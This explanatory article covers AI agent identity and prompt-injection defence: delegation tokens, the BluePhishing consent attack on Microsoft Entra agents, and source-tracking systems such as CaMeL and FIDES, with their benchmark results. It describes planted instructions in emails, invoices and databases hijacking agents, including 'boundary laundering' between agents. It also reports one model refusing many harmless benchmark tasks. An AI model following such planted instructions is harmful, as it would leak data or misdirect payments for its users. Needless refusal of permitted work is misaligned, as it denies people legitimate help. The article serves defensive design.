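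Verifying a signature doesn't establish who owns the key. An attacker can quickly generate a key pair, write "I am the finance director" and sign it, and the signature will be valid under his public key. The receiver therefore has to get the director's key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Software that accepts whichever key arrives with the message has the same flaw as Meta's support tool, which sent its code to an address the requester had just supplied.

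### A permission to spend €200

Suppose the finance director wants an agent to buy printer toner from an online shop for at most €200. She could give the agent her shop password, but then it could order anything, and the shop would record every order as hers. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* says this kind of credential sharing is common and warns that it leaves nobody clearly accountable.

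Instead, she can log in to her company's identity service and approve a delegation token, an expiring statement that she lets a particular agent do a particular thing. The service signs the token with its own private key.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's identity service |
| Who delegates | The finance director, by account number |
| Which agent acts | The purchasing agent, with its public key |
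| For which service | The toner shop |
| Scope | One order of printer toner, at most €200 including delivery |
| Valid | From 10:00 to 10:30 today |
| Token number | A number the issuer will never use again |

The agent's software holds the private key that matches the public key in the token. When the model chooses a cartridge, the software writes an order with the price, the delivery address and the token number, signs it with the private key, and sends it to the shop with the token.

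### What the shop checks

The shop already has the identity service's public key. Before it accepts the order, ordinary code makes five checks.

1. It verifies the issuer's signature on the token. A forged token fails because the attacker doesn't have the issuer's private key, and a genuine token with the limit raised to €2,000 fails because the text has changed.
2. It confirms that the token names this shop and hasn't expired. A token for a different shop fails here, as does one that somebody found in last week's logs.
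3. It verifies the agent's signature on the order, using the public key in the token. This stops a thief who has copied the token but not the agent's private key. It also stops anyone who changes the delivery address on the way to the shop.
4. It looks up the token number in a list of numbers already used. This stops a replay, in which an attacker records a genuine order and sends it again unchanged. Both signatures on a replayed order are valid.
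5. It compares the order with the scope. An order for €260 of toner fails, and so does one for a €150 headset, even though the real agent signed it.

The fourth check can fail if the shop has several servers. When two copies of an order arrive at once, each server may find the number unused and accept its copy. To prevent this, the servers need a shared list of used numbers that only one of them can update at a time. If a connection drops after the shop accepts an order, the agent may legitimately send it again, and the shop should return the original receipt instead of charging twice. The shop can delete a number once its token expires, because the second check will then reject the token.

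A token for several orders would also need a running total. If the shop only compared each order with the limit, an agent could place five orders of €190. If the token also worked at other shops, no shop would know what the agent had spent elsewhere, and only the issuer or the bank could enforce the limit. The token avoids both problems by allowing only one order at one shop.

Many agents carry credentials that can be used without the third check. A bearer token works for anyone who presents it, and so does an API key, a fixed secret that a program uses to log in to a service. NIST points out that neither proves who is using it. In one of Kirk and Daly's tests for Okta, an agent refused to put a token in the chat but posted a screenshot that showed it. Someone who copied the toner token from a screenshot would also need the agent's key to use it.

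The main standard for tying tokens to keys is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), published in 2023. It covers less than the check in the example, because the agent signs the web address and type of its request but not the contents. DPoP alone wouldn't protect the delivery address, so the shop would have to rely on an encrypted connection or ask for a separate signature on the order.

### Which parts already exist

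Most of these pieces exist, but no single standard combines them all. The closest match for the token is OAuth token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693. A program sends a token to an authorisation server, often with a second token that identifies the program, and receives a new one for a particular service. The new token can name both the user and the agent acting for her.

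Zitadel, which sells identity software, explains in *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)* that RFC 8693 also allows what the standard calls impersonation. The service then sees only the user. This is an intended feature, but for the toner order it would recreate the problem with the shared password. Zitadel's product supports token exchange that names the agent. Microsoft offers a similar arrangement. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) lists acting on a user's behalf as one of the three ways Microsoft's agents can log in.

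RFC 8693 defines fields for the director's and the agent's names but not for a spending limit. OAuth scopes are traditionally short labels, such as "purchase", though a later addition, Rich Authorization Requests, can carry details such as an amount. Chains of agents are another weak point. If the purchasing agent passes work to a second agent, the token can list both, but under the standard the earlier agents in a chain are listed for information only, and services should not consider them when deciding what to allow. NIST mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to narrow the permission each time one agent passes it to another.

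*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes adapting OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, to agents. The scheme uses one token for the user's identity, one for the agent's, and a delegation token that links them. It would also translate permissions written in ordinary language into precise rules that people can inspect. This translation matters because the director is more likely to say "get some toner, nothing too expensive" than to fill in a form, and a person or program then has to turn that request into a €200 spending limit.

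In an October 2025 white paper on agent identity, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, argued that existing standards work fairly well for agents inside one organisation but much less well when agents work across organisations or delegate to one another. The following spring, a group at the foundation told NIST that the identity infrastructure agents depend on "is still maturing in its use and deployment" (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

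Signed agent cards and client identity documents identify a program before anyone gives it permissions. A signature on an A2A agent card shows who published the card, but not whether a customer has authorised the agent. Zitadel notes that A2A leaves authorisation to whoever builds the system. Signing is also optional, so A2A's wide support doesn't show how many cards are signed.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, supports client identity documents. A program's developer publishes a description of the program at a web address, which serves as its identifier. A server can fetch the description and see which domain it came from. MCP's November 2025 version gives this method priority over letting programs register themselves. But Zitadel warns that the check covers only the document, not the program presenting it. In some set-ups, an impostor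 on the user's own computer can present a trusted program's address, so a program that can keep a secret should also prove that it holds a private key.

Signed payment mandates are the closest match to the toner order. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with the backing of more than 60 organisations. Under the protocol, a buyer who is present signs the final basket, while one who wants the agent to shop alone signs the conditions in advance, including a price limit. The signed mandate gives the shop and the bank evidence of what the buyer approved in case of a later dispute. As with A2A, the list of backers doesn't show how many purchases use mandates.

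Many developers still keep secrets in configuration files. Zitadel cites a count by the security company GitGuardian, which found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages in 2025. About one in eleven (2,117) still worked, so anyone who found one of those could have used it.

### NIST's plans for agent identity

NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative aims to support industry-led standards, encourage open-source protocols, and fund or carry out research on agent security and identity.

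Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper consists largely of questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. The toner token is one answer to the last question.

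The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST used the responses to draw up ten principles, which Booth et al. (2026) published on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Under the principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access. There should also be a record of its actions that the agent can't alter.

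On 15 September, NIST (2026) released final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that the guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. They apply to tokens generally, including those that AI agents carry.

The agent project is at an early stage. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the NCCoE outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.) The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and a resource hub, and a practice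 guide with worked examples is due at the end of the project. According to Biometric Update, NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy all ten principles.

A company that wants to deploy agents now therefore has principles and older standards to work from, but no finished NIST implementation guide. The US government is in a similar position. In August, the official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

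### A genuine token for an attacker's agent

The shop's five checks all depend on the identity service having issued the token to the right agent, so an attacker who gets the service to issue him a token doesn't need to forge anything.

In November 2026, several outlets reported that the security company Proofpoint had found a way to do this in Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for giving agents their own identities. Proofpoint called the technique BluePhishing, after the "blueprints" it exploits. Microsoft describes a blueprint as a template for creating agents, and one blueprint can have many agents. The agents have no passwords or keys of their own. Microsoft says the blueprint obtains tokens for them once a user or administrator has consented. Anyone with the blueprint's credentials can therefore act as its agents.

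IlSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio* describes the attack in some detail.

1. The attacker creates a blueprint in his own Entra account and keeps its credentials.
2. He sends an employee or administrator at the target organisation a link asking them to approve it.
3. If they approve, Entra adds a local copy of the blueprint's identity to the organisation's directory, with permission to create agents there.
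4. The attacker uses his credentials to create agents inside the organisation and obtain tokens for them. The agents can inherit permissions set on the blueprint.

Microsoft's service signs these tokens, so a shop or mail server that verified one would find nothing wrong. The mistake happened earlier, when somebody approved the wrong agent, and it may be hard to discover afterwards. In Proofpoint's tests, some inherited permissions were visible only in the tokens themselves, not in Entra's administration portal or through Microsoft's programming interface. One blueprint can create up to 250 agents, so an administrator who deletes a single suspicious agent may leave the attacker able to make more.

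BluePhishing is best treated as a demonstration, because the reported details come from tests. IlSoftware.it states that Proofpoint's research is a proof of concept and not a report of an observed campaign. The TechRadar headline *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* (Fadilpašić, 2026) suggests that criminals are already using the technique, but IlSoftware.it's description is more specific and fits the details better.

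Similar attacks that don't involve agents are common, though. The Hacker News' *The New Phishing Click* (2026) reports that a criminal service called EvilTokens compromised more than 340 organisations in five weeks after it opened in February. Its targets entered a short code on a real Microsoft page and completed their usual multi-factor login, which gave the attacker a token for their mail and files. The token was genuine, and resetting the password didn't cancel it.

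A November campaign used such logins to register devices. The security company Huntress found 468 of the attacker's devices in the directories of 305 organisations (Help Net Security, *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations*, 2026). Each registration gave the attacker a longer-lasting credential, and administrators had to delete the device to remove his access. An organisation likewise can't revoke an agent's identity if it doesn't know it has issued one.

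Narrow permissions limit the damage when someone approves a fake application. In an earlier campaign that Proofpoint studied, attackers used fake applications, including one posing as Adobe, and Proofpoint found evidence of account takeovers in only five cases. The applications asked for too little access to compromise an account by themselves, so attackers also needed victims to type their passwords into a phishing page.

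An attacker can also target a genuine supplier, without fooling anyone at the victim organisation. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) demonstrated in June that someone who controls a supplier's blueprint can add a credential to it and log in as any of its agents, in every organisation that uses them. The attack works even if each customer checked the supplier carefully and approved the right agent.

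Open registration is a simpler weakness. Under RFC 7591, a 2015 standard, a program can register itself with an authorisation server and receive an identifier. This is useful for agents, which may need to connect to services their developers had never heard of. But if the server registers anyone who asks, an attacker can register a program under a trusted agent's name and then ask users to approve it. The identifier only shows that the same program has come back. Zitadel recommends keeping open registration off by default and requiring something the server can verify, such as a client identity document or an administrator's approval.

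To counter BluePhishing, Proofpoint recommends restricting employees' ability to approve agents from unverified suppliers. A company could let only a few trained administrators approve them. An attacker would then have far fewer people to target, though administrators can be deceived too, and employees would wait longer for useful tools.

### Privacy and the power of issuers

Critics also object to giving every agent an identity, and some of their objections apply even if nobody makes a mistake. If an agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bookshop and a recruitment site, those businesses can combine their records into a profile of its owner. SpruceID, a company that sells identity technology, wants every agent's identifier to lead back to a responsible legal person. That would help fraud victims, but it could also end anonymous browsing for people who browse through agents.

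Engineers can reduce the first problem by giving the agent a different identifier for each business. OpenID Connect already allows this for people. The issuer would keep the list that connects the identifiers and could disclose it in a legal dispute. The toner shop doesn't need the director's name either, only proof that someone with a valid account approved the purchase. The shop will probably learn who she is from the delivery address, so separate identifiers help most with services that don't deliver or charge for anything.

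Hiding the agent's visits from the issuer is harder, because the issuer names the shop in each token. The director's own phone could sign the tokens instead, under a credential that the issuer renews once a month. But the issuer would still learn about the visits if shops asked it whether it had cancelled the credential. Very short-lived tokens make that check unnecessary, but they require more frequent contact with whoever issues them.

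Critics also worry about concentration. A small shop can't track keys from every company in Europe, so it may accept tokens from only a handful of large providers. Those providers could then cut off an agent everywhere by suspending one account, and few shops might deal with an open-source agent that someone runs at home. The usual reply is that the standards are open and that anyone with a web domain can publish a key or a client identity document. That is true, but shops can still refuse issuers they don't know.

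A commenter from Hushmesh, replying to NIST's August post, points out that anyone who relies on an agent's identity also relies on the organisation behind it, including its staff and the way it stores keys. These dependencies add up when agents from several organisations work together. Another commenter, from Atsign, describes a design in which each agent makes its own key on the machine where it runs and the owner's server checks every request. Both companies are promoting their own technology. Atsign's design reduces reliance on a large provider, but the shop would still need a reason to trust the owner's server.

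These objections are strongest against a single permanent identifier that every agent must show everywhere, and much weaker against the toner token, which names one shop and lasts half an hour. The token also exposes less than sharing a password, as many people do now. An agent with the director's password reveals her full account to the shop and can read her order history. A sensible rule would be to ask for no more identification than the action needs. An agent reading a public web page needs none, while one opening a bank account should be traceable to a person.

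Consumers may have to wait for credentials that link a personal agent to its owner. NIST reports that work on them is still in its early phases, and it expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature on the toner order proves that something with access to the agent's private key signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the agent was working properly. If a web page containing a forged user message causes the model to order toner for the attacker's address, the agent's software will sign that order like any other. The order will pass all five checks, because it is for toner and costs less than €200.

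The issuer's signature also proves that the identity service approved this permission for this agent. It shows that the director approved it only if the service identified her correctly. In the ServiceNow case, the platform mistook a stranger for an administrator, so a signed token issued then would have carried the administrator's name. The signature also doesn't prove that the director read what she approved or that the company needed toner.

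Putting more in the token can narrow some of these gaps. If the token listed the company's delivery address, the shop would reject an order sent to the attacker's. But the director can't foresee everything, and a token that specified the exact cartridge, price and supplier would leave the agent with little to do.

The limit at least caps the loss from a single token. If the agent can obtain new tokens without asking, however, an attacker who controls it could get 50 in a day and spend

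$$50 \times €200 = €10{,}000.$$

Asking the director to approve each purchase would close that gap in theory, but NIST warns that people who face constant approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. The identity service could instead track the agent's daily spending itself and refuse to issue another token once the total reaches, say, €400.

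## Deciding outside the model what a message may do

The shop can't tell from the toner order whether the agent acted on the director's request or on a forged message in a web page. The company could tell if its own software recorded where each piece of text came from, and the software could use that record to decide which actions to allow. A check outside the model can work even when the model is wrong, as Leong's check on deletions did.

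### Permission from the source, not the text

Under this approach, what a message can make an agent do depends on the message's recorded source. An attacker can write any claim, and the model may accept it, but the record stays the same. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what influences an agent, gives the reason: "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone". For example, a payment of £3,200 is fine if the finance director ordered it, but suspicious if the instruction came from a line in an invoice.

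The rule has two parts, because an attacker can influence either the choice of an action or its details. For a proposed action $a$, let $C(a)$ be the inputs that led the agent to choose it. Let $S(a)$ be the inputs that supplied its sensitive arguments, meaning the details that could do harm if they were wrong, such as a payee's account number. Let $T(a)$ be the sources that the company trusts for this action. The software runs $a$ only if

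$$\text{source}(x) \in T(a) \quad \text{for every } x \in C(a) \cup S(a).$$

When the director asks the agent to pay the printing firm £3,200, the decision to pay and the amount come from her message. The account number comes from the company's supplier records, and only a reference number, which isn't sensitive, comes from the invoice, so the software allows the payment. If a forged note in the invoice changes the account number, that sensitive argument now comes from the invoice, and the software stops the payment. It also stops a request from the intern who has taken the director's name, because it records his own account as the source of his message.

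Working out what belongs in $C(a)$ is difficult because the software can't see which sentence led the model to make a particular tool call. The safe assumption is that everything the model has read influenced the call, but then an agent that has opened one stranger's email can't send money or data for the rest of the conversation. To avoid this, engineers have to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

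### CaMeL's two models

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models, one that can use tools and one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on his idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. She adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

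1. The planning model reads her request and writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it. It never sees the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the name and address in a fixed format. The interpreter stores them without showing them to the planning model.
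4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Values inherit the tags of whatever they came from, so Bob's address carries the tag of the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

An attacker might add a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox. The second model may fall for it, but it has no tools, and the program contains no step that forwards the mailbox.

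The attacker can still get the second model to return his own address as Bob's. Willison's original design would then have sent him the document. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw, which CaMeL's tags and policies address. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a policy under which the software sends email without asking only if the recipient is on a trusted list. For any other address, it can ask the user. Separating the two models therefore protects the choice of action, $C(a)$, and the policies protect the sensitive arguments, $S(a)$.

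### How Microsoft's FIDES differs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program in advance, but FIDES's planner chooses one step at a time and can read trusted results as they arrive. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, which is enough for a task such as forwarding three emails to the user on Slack.

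Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what an email contains. If the planner opens the variable holding the email, FIDES marks the whole conversation as untrusted, and the policy blocks any later action with serious consequences. The planner can instead have an isolated model answer a narrow question, such as whether any email contains a meeting request. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions. The attacker could still cause a false "yes" and put an unwanted meeting in the calendar. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests because few tasks needed it.

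FIDES also tracks who may read each piece of data. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, a summary of both can go only to

$$\{A,B,C\} \cap \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}.$$

For trust, FIDES can instead take the union of the sets of possible writers. Anyone who could have written to either document could have influenced the summary, so the combined set is $\{A,B,C,D\}$. The list of readers limits a leak even when an attacker has influenced the agent, because the software won't send the data to anyone outside the list.

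### An emailed request for the customer file

In Varonis's test, the agent Pinchy sent a customer export to a supposed colleague who had asked for it by email. Suppose a company puts a similar agent behind a policy that lets it send a file only if the mailbox's owner chose to send it, the address came from her or the company's contact list, and the recipient is allowed to read it. If someone then emails to ask for the file at an outside address, the result depends on what the owner has asked the agent to do.

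| The owner's request | Who chose to send the file | Source of the address | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise my new emails" | The email's author | The email | Blocked |
| "Send him the customer file he wants" | The owner | The email | Held for approval |
| "Send the customer file to our auditors" | The owner | The contact list | Sent, if the auditors may read it |
| "Do whatever the email says" | The email's author | The email | Blocked, or shown to her as a proposal |

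If a user asks for a summary of an email, the agent's program has no step for sending files, and nothing in the email can add one. The user will still see in the summary that somebody wants a file.

If she asked the agent to send the file, she made that choice herself, but the address came from the email. If the request is genuine, perhaps from a colleague working at home, she can choose his work address from the contact list so that the file doesn't go to an address found only in the email. The auditors' request passes without any question if the person responsible for the data has already listed the auditors as readers.

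The last request is the hardest, because the planning model can't write a program whose steps are in an email it isn't allowed to read. In many of the banking tasks that Costa and colleagues tested, the user similarly asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked the resulting payment or change of details. Costa and colleagues count these as failures that occurred "as intended".

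OpenAI's rules let a user give authority to an email, but the owner may not have read the email, so she hasn't chosen the specific action or recipient. She could approve a short list of actions in advance, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message, and let the email determine only which one the agent takes. Or the agent could turn the email into a specific proposal, such as sending a particular file to a particular address, and show it to her. If she approves, both the choice and the address now come from her.

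### Fewer attacks and fewer finished tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Excluding cases the benchmark misjudged, the undefended agent carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks, and FIDES with its policies carried out none. With the policies switched off, FIDES carried out 21, because the planner could open an untrusted variable and then follow the instructions in it.

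The zero should be treated with some caution because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own data won't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and may mark one as trusted by mistake.

The policies also prevented the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks. These are the completion rates with no attack under way.

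| Type of task | No defence | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The paper reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, which is an ordinary agent under the same policies. But averaged equally over the four types of task, FIDES completed about 50% of its tasks, compared with about 84% for the undefended agent. A better model, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

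In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models. They adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent hands work to specialised agents, and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up. Every agent used CaMeL without policies, so the results show only the effect of separating CaMeL's two models.

| Model | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, CaMeL | Tasks done, no defence | Tasks done, CaMeL |
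|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack on the older models, but it halved the number of tasks GPT-4.1 completed. The drop was smaller for stronger models. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and these refusals make its figures look worse than they should. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

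With CaMeL, GPT-5.5 lost 13 points with no measured gain in security. But the best models may still need CaMeL, because the benchmark uses known attacks, and Edelman and colleagues' newer forgeries often worked on GPT-5.4. CaMeL's protection against added steps doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a larger drop in completed tasks with CaMeL. In its test on the original AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. With SecureClaw, it completed 59. CaMeL had to be adapted for the test, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

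The two systems also differ in how many tokens they add. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, built versions of CaMeL and FIDES for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used. The FIDES version added 29.6 times as many, because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

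### When one agent's data becomes another's orders

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests all exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, the researchers asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator put the summary into a message to the agent that handles notifications. That agent's planning model treated the message, including the planted instruction, as its user's request and added a step that emailed the data to the outside address.

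Every agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the database text lost its tag when it became part of a message. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". The same thing may have happened in the TrustFork run where an instruction from a backup file reached a second subagent through the orchestrator.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the coordinator can write "send the attached summary to Julie" but can't paste the summary into the instruction. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the instruction, and the data keeps its tags. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL on any of the five models. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%, and GPT-4.1's fell to 24.7%.

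Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, address a different weakness, which is that CaMeL checks each tool call only when it reaches it. A plan can run for a long time before a policy stops it at the last step. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take and checks the map before anything runs. One of its example rules is

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big),$$

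where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path" and "tainted" means that the value came from an untrusted source. The rules can also cover the order of events, for example that a security agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, the software shows the planning model the path that broke it and asks for a repair. CaMeLoT simplifies loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

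### Source checks in products

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), most agents in use rely on either a defensive system prompt or a hand-written list of permitted items. With FIDES, each piece of content carries one label for trust and another for confidentiality, and the framework checks both labels before a sensitive tool runs.

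GitHub, the code-hosting service, uses a simpler method for agents that work on software projects. Anyone can comment on a public project, so a stranger can put instructions where an agent will read them. A gateway between the agent and GitHub checks each author's relationship to the project and whether the project has accepted the content into its main code. Before the model sees the content, the gateway removes anything below the trust level the developer set and logs what it removed.

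Filtering out strangers' text works well when an agent can do its job without it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* recommends that agents which update documentation read only content from people with an explicit relationship to the project. An agent that sorts bug reports can't use such a strict filter, since many useful reports come from outsiders, so its developer has to limit what the agent can do after reading them.

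### Asking a person through another channel

When the rule can't settle a request, the software can ask a person to confirm it out of band. Whether this works depends on whom the software contacts, how it finds them and what exactly they approve.

The software should contact whoever can authorize the action, who may not be the person apparently asking for it. For the customer file, that could be the manager responsible for customer data. For a change to the printing firm's bank account, the finance director can approve the payment, but only the firm can confirm the new account.

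The contact details have to come from a record made before the request, such as the staff directory or a signed contract, because a phone number in the suspicious email may lead back to the attacker. If the directory entry was changed last week, the software should use an older number or a second contact, because an attacker may have made the change. The answer also has to come back through the chosen channel. Costello got past ServiceNow's confirmation step by sending the approval himself.

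Approval has to cover the exact action. Suppose the manager approves "send the customer file" and the agent fills in the address afterwards. Anyone who can influence the agent can then choose who receives the file. The question should include the file, the full address and any message that goes with it. The software can calculate a hash $h$, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes, when it asks the question. It then runs the action only if

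$$h(\text{action about to run}) = h(\text{action approved}).$$

As with the toner token, it should accept each approval only once and for a limited time.

### Approval fatigue and misleading prompts

Others share NIST's worry that people will approve requests without reading them. Willison quotes Debenedetti and colleagues, who admit that CaMeL burdens users and that "user fatigue" is a known problem. He adds that even careful people make mistakes when they are tired. Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email in March 2025 while jet-lagged. Costa and colleagues also warn of "confirmation fatigue". These warnings are plausible, but they don't establish how often people wrongly approve an agent's request, and Hunt's mistake involved an ordinary phishing email.

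Owners get into the habit of approving requests without reading them because approval is almost always the right answer. If an agent asks its owner 50 questions a day and one in 10,000 concerns an attack, she will face an attack about once every 200 days.

Source records can reduce the number of questions the software asks. In an example from Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, Alex's agent prepares to send Marco a summary of an email from Priya. If Priya copied Marco on the original, he was already entitled to read it, so the agent can send the summary without asking. The software can then ask only when a recipient would learn something new.

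Even someone who reads every prompt can approve the wrong thing if the prompt is misleading. EvilTokens' victims didn't realise they were approving the attacker's login. In Imperva's scenario, the app cut off a contact's name. An approval prompt that cut off a long email address in the same way could hide the part that shows it belongs to an outsider.

Ordinary code should write the confirmation prompt shown to the owner, using the actual arguments of the tool call. If the agent's model writes the prompt, text from an attacker's email may influence it, and "send the report to Dan" could hide an address that isn't Dan's. The prompt should show the full address and where it came from. "This address appears only in the email you received at 9:14" gives the owner more information than "Are you sure?"

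### Hijacked accounts and false facts

The rule fails if an attacker controls a source the company trusts, such as the director's chat account. The company can limit the damage by letting each source authorize as few actions as possible. A message from that account might be enough to authorize payments to existing suppliers, while paying a new supplier would require confirmation by phone.

False information can also do harm without changing any action. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that instructs the isolated model to produce an empty summary. The agent still performs the requested steps, but the user receives a blank message and may miss something important. An email could also give the wrong time for a meeting or falsely report that a competitor had a poor quarter. If the user asked for a summary of the email, the software has no reason to block it. A stricter policy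 could bar all untrusted content from the summary, but then the agent couldn't summarise email from outsiders.

An attacker may also be able to choose between steps already in the plan. If a program says to call one agent when a web page contains a certain word and a different agent otherwise, the author of the page decides which call happens. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering" and accept that multi-CaMeL allows it. Branch steering matters more for agents that operate websites. Foerster and colleagues found that their checks could not reliably distinguish fake cookie banners from real ones, and that broadening the checks made the agent less useful.

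The tracking can have gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, argue that a guarantee of this kind "holds only where the tracking reaches", and they found places where CaMeL fails to track what a value depends on. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email contains a deadline. When the email has no deadline, the program skips the change, and CaMeL may still label "urgent" as trusted, even though its value depended on whether the email contained a deadline. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this fault, so its clean test results don't prove that the software always enforces the rule.

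### Writing the policies

Somebody also has to decide which sources to trust, which arguments are sensitive and who may read each file, and update those decisions when the company adds a tool or an employee changes jobs. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about leaving this to users: "I have enough trouble thinking through those myself." GitHub avoids some of the work by using relationships it already records. A company could likewise start from its existing file permissions, though any mistakes in those would carry over to the agent.

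A correct policy can still allow an agent to make a poor decision. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. Without opening them, GPT-4o decided from the amount alone that one transaction was suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the amount came from a trusted source, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

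The lost usefulness is partly deliberate. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who recommend designs that stop agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". Some tasks, such as investigating a fault or dealing with a customer's complaint, require an agent to read something unexpected and change its plan. A company could let an agent do this freely while the agent has no access to private data and no way to send or change anything. The agent would then pass its findings to a person or a more restricted agent. The restricted agent would have to treat those findings as data, because otherwise it could follow an attacker's instructions contained in them.
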